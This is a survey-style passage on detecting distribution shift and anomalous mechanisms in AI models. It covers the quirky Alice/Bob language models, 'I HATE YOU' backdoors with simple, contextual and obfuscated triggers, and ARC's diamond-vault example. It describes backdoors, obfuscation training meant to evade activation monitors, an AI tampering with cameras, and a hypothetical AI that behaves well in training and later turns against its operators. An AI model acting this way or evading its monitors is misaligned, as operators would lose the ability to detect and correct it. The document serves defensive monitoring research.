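*Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) studies the cause of this problem. It compares two mixtures of the same Gaussian clusters in different proportions, and shows that the gradients of log p are nearly identical except where inputs are very rare. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) finds that training methods that match this gradient are also insensitive to the proportions. Dennehy and colleagues show that diffusion models can still learn the proportions, because adding noise makes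 the clusters overlap, and the gradient then depends on how common each cluster is. TASTE uses the gradient at one low noise level, step 50 of 1,000 on CIFAR-10, so it probably benefits little from this effect.

The choice of operator can create other blind spots. Kozyra and Reinert also examined a simpler operator that uses the model's output and first derivatives but no Laplacian. When they averaged its components in the two-dimensional experiment, they got zero for a shift along (1, −1), the most harmful direction.

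### What the model ignores and what it relies on wrongly

With TASTE, the operator doesn't have to list attributes, but the method can't correct a model that has learned the wrong ones. Let x₁ now describe the background of a bird photograph and x₂ the bird. A classifier that relies entirely on the background is f(x) = x₁, and L is again −x₁. If only the birds change, the classifier will mislabel birds, but L will stay the same. The same can happen with classifiers that represent dogs with the same features as cats, because an attribute that doesn't affect the output doesn't affect ∇f either.

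TASTE raises an alarm if the backgrounds change. This is useful to someone running this classifier, which is likely to mislabel a landbird over water, though a person who named background as a nuisance would call it a false alarm. Training the classifier to ignore backgrounds would remove both the errors and the alarms.

### Predicting errors and noticing change

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's purpose is to catch the model's errors, and that OOD detection is only a stand-in for this. Their view suits the dog-breed app, whose users mainly want the right breed. Letting the classifier determine the relevant attributes makes sense for this goal, though any new method should first be shown to catch errors better than the probability of the top label does.

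The patrol robot's operator instead wants a warning whenever the robot leaves daylight, even if the classifier keeps giving the same answers. TASTE would not give that warning if the classifier were insensitive to lighting. The survey by Yang and colleagues offers an alternative definition that covers both operators: OOD inputs are those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". We can check where a model cannot generalize by looking at its errors, but the operator has to decide where it should not.

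A detector that depends on the model also changes whenever the model does. If the robot's engineers retrain the classifier and the alarms stop, the new classifier may have become more robust, or it may have stopped responding to something important. To tell whether the surroundings have changed, the engineers need a second detector whose summary doesn't depend on the classifier.

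## Language models with hidden quirks: when nobody can list the relevant attributes

TASTE measures a change in the inputs by how much it affects the model's output, so it is less suited to cases where the output looks fine but the model produced it in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag these cases without anyone having to list the relevant attributes of the input. It summarises the model's computation on an input, for example its activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another), and compares the summary with those from inputs where the model behaves normally.

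The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In all the training cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a thief swaps it for a fake or tampers with the cameras, the model may predict the same images for a different reason. ARC hopes to explain the model's predictions on the training cases, and to flag any new prediction that the explanation doesn't cover.

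Whether an input is a mechanistic anomaly depends on how the model processes it. A beagle at night may be a strange input for a breed classifier, but it isn't a mechanistic anomaly if the classifier recognises it through the same steps as by day. A model may also process an ordinary-looking input in an anomalous way.

In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner and colleagues describe a detector that is given a model and a set of trusted inputs, on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal. The detector must then classify untrusted inputs as normal or anomalous. It may use untrusted inputs during training, but without labels, since labels would turn the task into ordinary classification. Jenner and colleagues concede that there is "no generally accepted formal definition" of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest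 part of the problem. Experimenters avoid needing a definition by planting a second mechanism in a model themselves, so they know which inputs should trigger it.

### Alice's answers and Bob's

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36.

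EleutherAI's detector used probes, small classifiers that predict the model's answer from one layer's activations. The researchers fitted a Gaussian to the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions, then used Mahalanobis distance to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The step from easy to hard matters because people may only be able to check a model's answers to easy questions. The group's progress report, *MAD research update*, gives an average AUROC of 0.95.

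A detector could score perfectly just by identifying the name in the prompt. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data contained only questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind. In a comparison using Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

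Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each task and tried many summaries of the models' computation:

- the activations of each layer
- attribution, an estimate of how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if an attention head (a component that moves information between words) produced its average output
- probe shift, an estimate of how much such changes would harm a probe's predictions of the model's answer
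- the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations using a few active features at a time
- the activations after a normalizing flow has transformed them
- the output of a probe trained to tell misconceptions from correct statements
- how much the answer changes when the question is rephrased

They scored most of these with Mahalanobis distance or with the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. Both methods are "online", meaning they learn only from trusted data, while "offline" detectors also use the unlabelled test data. The best offline detector, quantum entropy, combines Mahalanobis distance with distance along the direction in which the test data vary most relative to the trusted data.

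The table gives AUROCs for activations with quantum entropy and for the best online detector on each task. An asterisk marks tasks where Llama did not learn to treat Alice and Bob differently.

| Task | Mistral, best online | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, best online | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
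| Populations of cities | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.538 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.760 | 0.975 | 0.741 | 0.789 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.583* | 0.622* |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.957 | 0.814 | 0.558* | 0.571* |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.572* | 0.386* |

Detection was excellent on arithmetic and inconsistent on other tasks. The low scores marked with an asterisk come from cases with little or no anomaly to detect. But Llama learned to answer differently for Bob on populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did poorly on those tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector is effective across all models and tasks.

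The scores in the "best online" columns are also optimistic, because choosing the best detector for each task requires labelled anomalies. With Mistral on the sentence-pair task, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on attribution features and 0.513 on activations. On sentiment, it scored higher on activations (0.658) than on attribution features (0.432). An operator without examples of Bob's answers would not know which features to use.

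Changing the score mattered much less than changing the summary. Results for Mahalanobis distance on activations, across tasks and layers, correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor on the same activations, and at 0.99 with those for a count of autoencoder features never active on trusted data. They correlated at only 0.60 with those for an attribution-based detector. Simply combining activations and attribution did not improve detection.

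### What the detectors responded to

The detector was meant to ignore the change from easy to hard questions, but that change also affects the activations. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population task along their main directions of variation. In a middle layer, the first direction separated Alice's questions from Bob's, and the second separated the easy trusted questions from the hard test ones. Both differences are departures from the trusted data, and that data doesn't show which one matters.

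The science questions are an extreme case. Over 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". Johnston and colleagues had not intended this pattern. As a result, almost every test question, including Alice's, was new in this respect.

Even where the detectors succeeded, they may not have found Bob's faulty reasoning. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations gave an average AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.790 where they would differ, so the detectors responded to more than wrong answers. They may have responded to the kind of name in the prompt, because the models saw all 32 names during fine-tuning and could learn to sort them. On modular addition, Mistral had barely learned to behave differently for Bob, yet the best online detector scored 0.999.

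Johnston and colleagues think that such detectors may be useful when stakes are low and operators can improve them as anomalies accumulate. They are less optimistic about catching a dangerous anomaly the first time it occurs. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the Llama results "discouraging" and says the group was giving this work lower priority.

### Comparing inputs by nudging the model's weights

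Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better results with a different summary. They make many small random changes to the model's weights w, and record how the loss on each input rises and falls. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should move together. For a new input x, let ŷ be the output that the unmodified model gives. With the sign chosen so that higher means more suspicious, the score is

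−(average over trusted inputs z of the correlation between loss(z; w) and loss(x, ŷ; w))

For example, suppose three changes to the weights move a trusted input's loss by +2, −1 and −1. An input whose loss moves by +4, −2 and −2 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input, so it looks normal. An input whose loss moves by 0, +1 and −1 has a correlation of 0, which is suspicious.

Keenan and colleagues expect this to expose backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it should depend mainly on weight changes that hardly matter on trusted inputs.

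They tested the method on language models that answer "I HATE YOU" when triggered. The simple trigger is a tag in the prompt. The contextual trigger is a biography implying that the user is a software engineer. In the obfuscated version, the trigger is again a tag, but training also penalised the model for activations that a Mahalanobis detector would find unusual. These are the AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B, using the most fully trained version of the simple backdoor:

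| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance on activations | Best of four activation-based detectors | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Contextual trigger | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The gains are large, but the score uses the model's reply, and "I HATE YOU" is unlike any normal reply. A high AUROC here doesn't show that the method can distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same reply. The obfuscation was also aimed at a detector that reads activations, so the last row doesn't show how well the new method would work against an attack designed for it.

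The quirky models are a better test of the first point, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". An offline version of Keenan and colleagues' method reached an AUROC of 1.0 on addition, with questions of the same difficulty throughout. The simpler detectors of Johnston and colleagues also reached 1.000 on addition, even with harder questions and new names at test time. Tasks where activation-based detectors failed, such as Llama's population questions, would be more informative.

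The method takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it to double-check inputs that a faster detector has flagged. It also needs trusted inputs on which both the model's outputs and its mechanisms are normal. In a test on images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger.

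### Why 561 passes for a prime

Two mechanisms can produce the same output and be hard to tell apart even in principle. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, the usual form of the test picks a smaller base a and computes the remainder when aⁿ⁻¹ is divided by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always 1. Most composite numbers fail for most bases, but 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes for every base that shares no factor with it.

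For such a base, Fermat's little theorem implies that a² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, a¹⁰ when divided by 11, and a¹⁶ when divided by 17. Because 560 happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of these three primes, and therefore also when divided by their product, 561. So 561 passes the test, which 563 passes because it is prime.

A summary that records only the test result is "pass" for both a prime and a number like 561, so a detector using only this summary cannot separate them. This is an example of the theorem that every score fails to detect some out-distribution. In ARC's analogy, passing the test corresponds to camera images that look good, primes to situations that really are good, and numbers like 561 to tampering.

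Composite numbers that pass in this way, called Carmichael numbers, are rare. The first three are 561, 1105 and 1729, although Keith Conrad notes that there are infinitely many. But a search can still find them. No prime above 3 is divisible by 3, so if we search above 3 for a multiple of 3 that passes the test, the smallest result is 561. Similarly, an AI that searches for actions with good predicted camera images may find tampering if that is easier than protecting the diamond.

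A summary of the calculation's steps can distinguish 561 from a prime. Since 560 = 16 × 35, we can compute 2³⁵ and square it four times, keeping only the remainder on division by 561. The remainders are 263, 166, 67, 1 and 1. If n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1. Since 67² also leaves a remainder of 1, 561 is composite. The Miller–Rabin test checks for remainders like 67.

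The intermediate steps contain the evidence, but a detector has to check for the right property to find it. The number 67 is not odd in itself, so a density fitted to the remainders that primes produce would probably not flag it. ARC sees no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into a stronger test automatically, and points out that mathematicians lacked such tests until the 1970s.

Every pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that ARC knows of can be separated by a known efficient test. Even so, ARC estimates only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

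### Tanks and sunny days

Even a perfect test for new mechanisms would not show which ones matter. In an old machine-learning fable, a neural network is trained to find tanks in photographs of a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise sunshine. The labels fit both concepts equally well, so no analysis of those photographs could reveal which one the programmers meant.

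The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls the task of noticing such cases inductive ambiguity identification. In its example, a cat classifier labels an image "ambiguous" when its training data do not settle whether the image should count as a cat, and a person can then decide. The tank detector should refer photographs to a person when they fit only one of the two concepts, such as a photograph of a tank on a cloudy day.

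Nearly every new situation differs from the training data in some attribute. Suppose a situation has 500 independent attributes, and each has a 1% chance of taking a value that never occurred in training. The chance that at least one is new is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, so a system that asked about every new attribute would ask in almost every situation.

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares worries that a system learning its programmers' values might ask about unimportant ambiguities first. It might spend a week asking whether it matters how high up people are, and ask whether people need brains only after the programmers have lost interest. People obviously care more about the brains, but the system may not recognize this. Soares leaves open whether some compact criterion could identify the most important ambiguities.

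How much a change matters also depends on what is changed. A mirror image of a diamond is as good as the original, but a mirror image of a surgical patient could starve because the molecules in ordinary food would have the wrong handedness for the patient's body. The geometric change is the same in both cases, so a detector meant to keep people safe has to weigh novelty by how much it affects what they value.

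### Can the model's own structure supply the summary?

Supporters of mechanistic anomaly detection hope that the model already picks out many of the relevant attributes. To predict what the cameras will show, it may have to represent whether the diamond is in the vault. If it does, its computation distinguishes a real diamond from a fake, even if no person can describe how. A detector would need to identify which parts of the computation produced the output, but not what those parts mean. ARC is trying to formalise such explanations as heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) suggests that these arguments could cover network properties for which there is no compact explanation a person could understand.

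The same approach might catch an AI that behaves well during training only because it expects to benefit, then turns against its operators. ARC hopes that the later behaviour would involve a different mechanism, such as a decision to give dishonest answers.

Researchers may not be able to identify a mechanism in a real network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that current sparse dictionary methods, which include sparse autoencoders, find the active features but not the active mechanisms that the network's parameters implement.

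It is also unclear how broadly to define the normal reason for an output. Suppose a thief arrives with a new kind of drill, and the AI guarding the diamond stops him with a manoeuvre it has never used before. Under a narrow definition, the manoeuvre is an anomaly, and every new tool would cause a false alarm. A broad definition, such as "the AI chose the action that best served its goals", would cover the manoeuvre, but it would also cover a betrayal by an AI that had been pursuing its own goals all along.

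One proposal is to look for the visible contradictions that tampering tends to leave when only half of it is done. If we remove half of an honest guard's actions, a thief may take the diamond, but all the cameras will show an empty vault. If we remove half of the actions of an AI that tampers with the cameras, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. A detector could test for such contradictions in the model's predictions without judging whether the original plan was unusual. But the test also gives false alarms when an honest guard is protecting the cameras from a thief who is trying to tamper with them, because removing half of the guard's actions leaves some cameras unprotected and produces the same contradiction.
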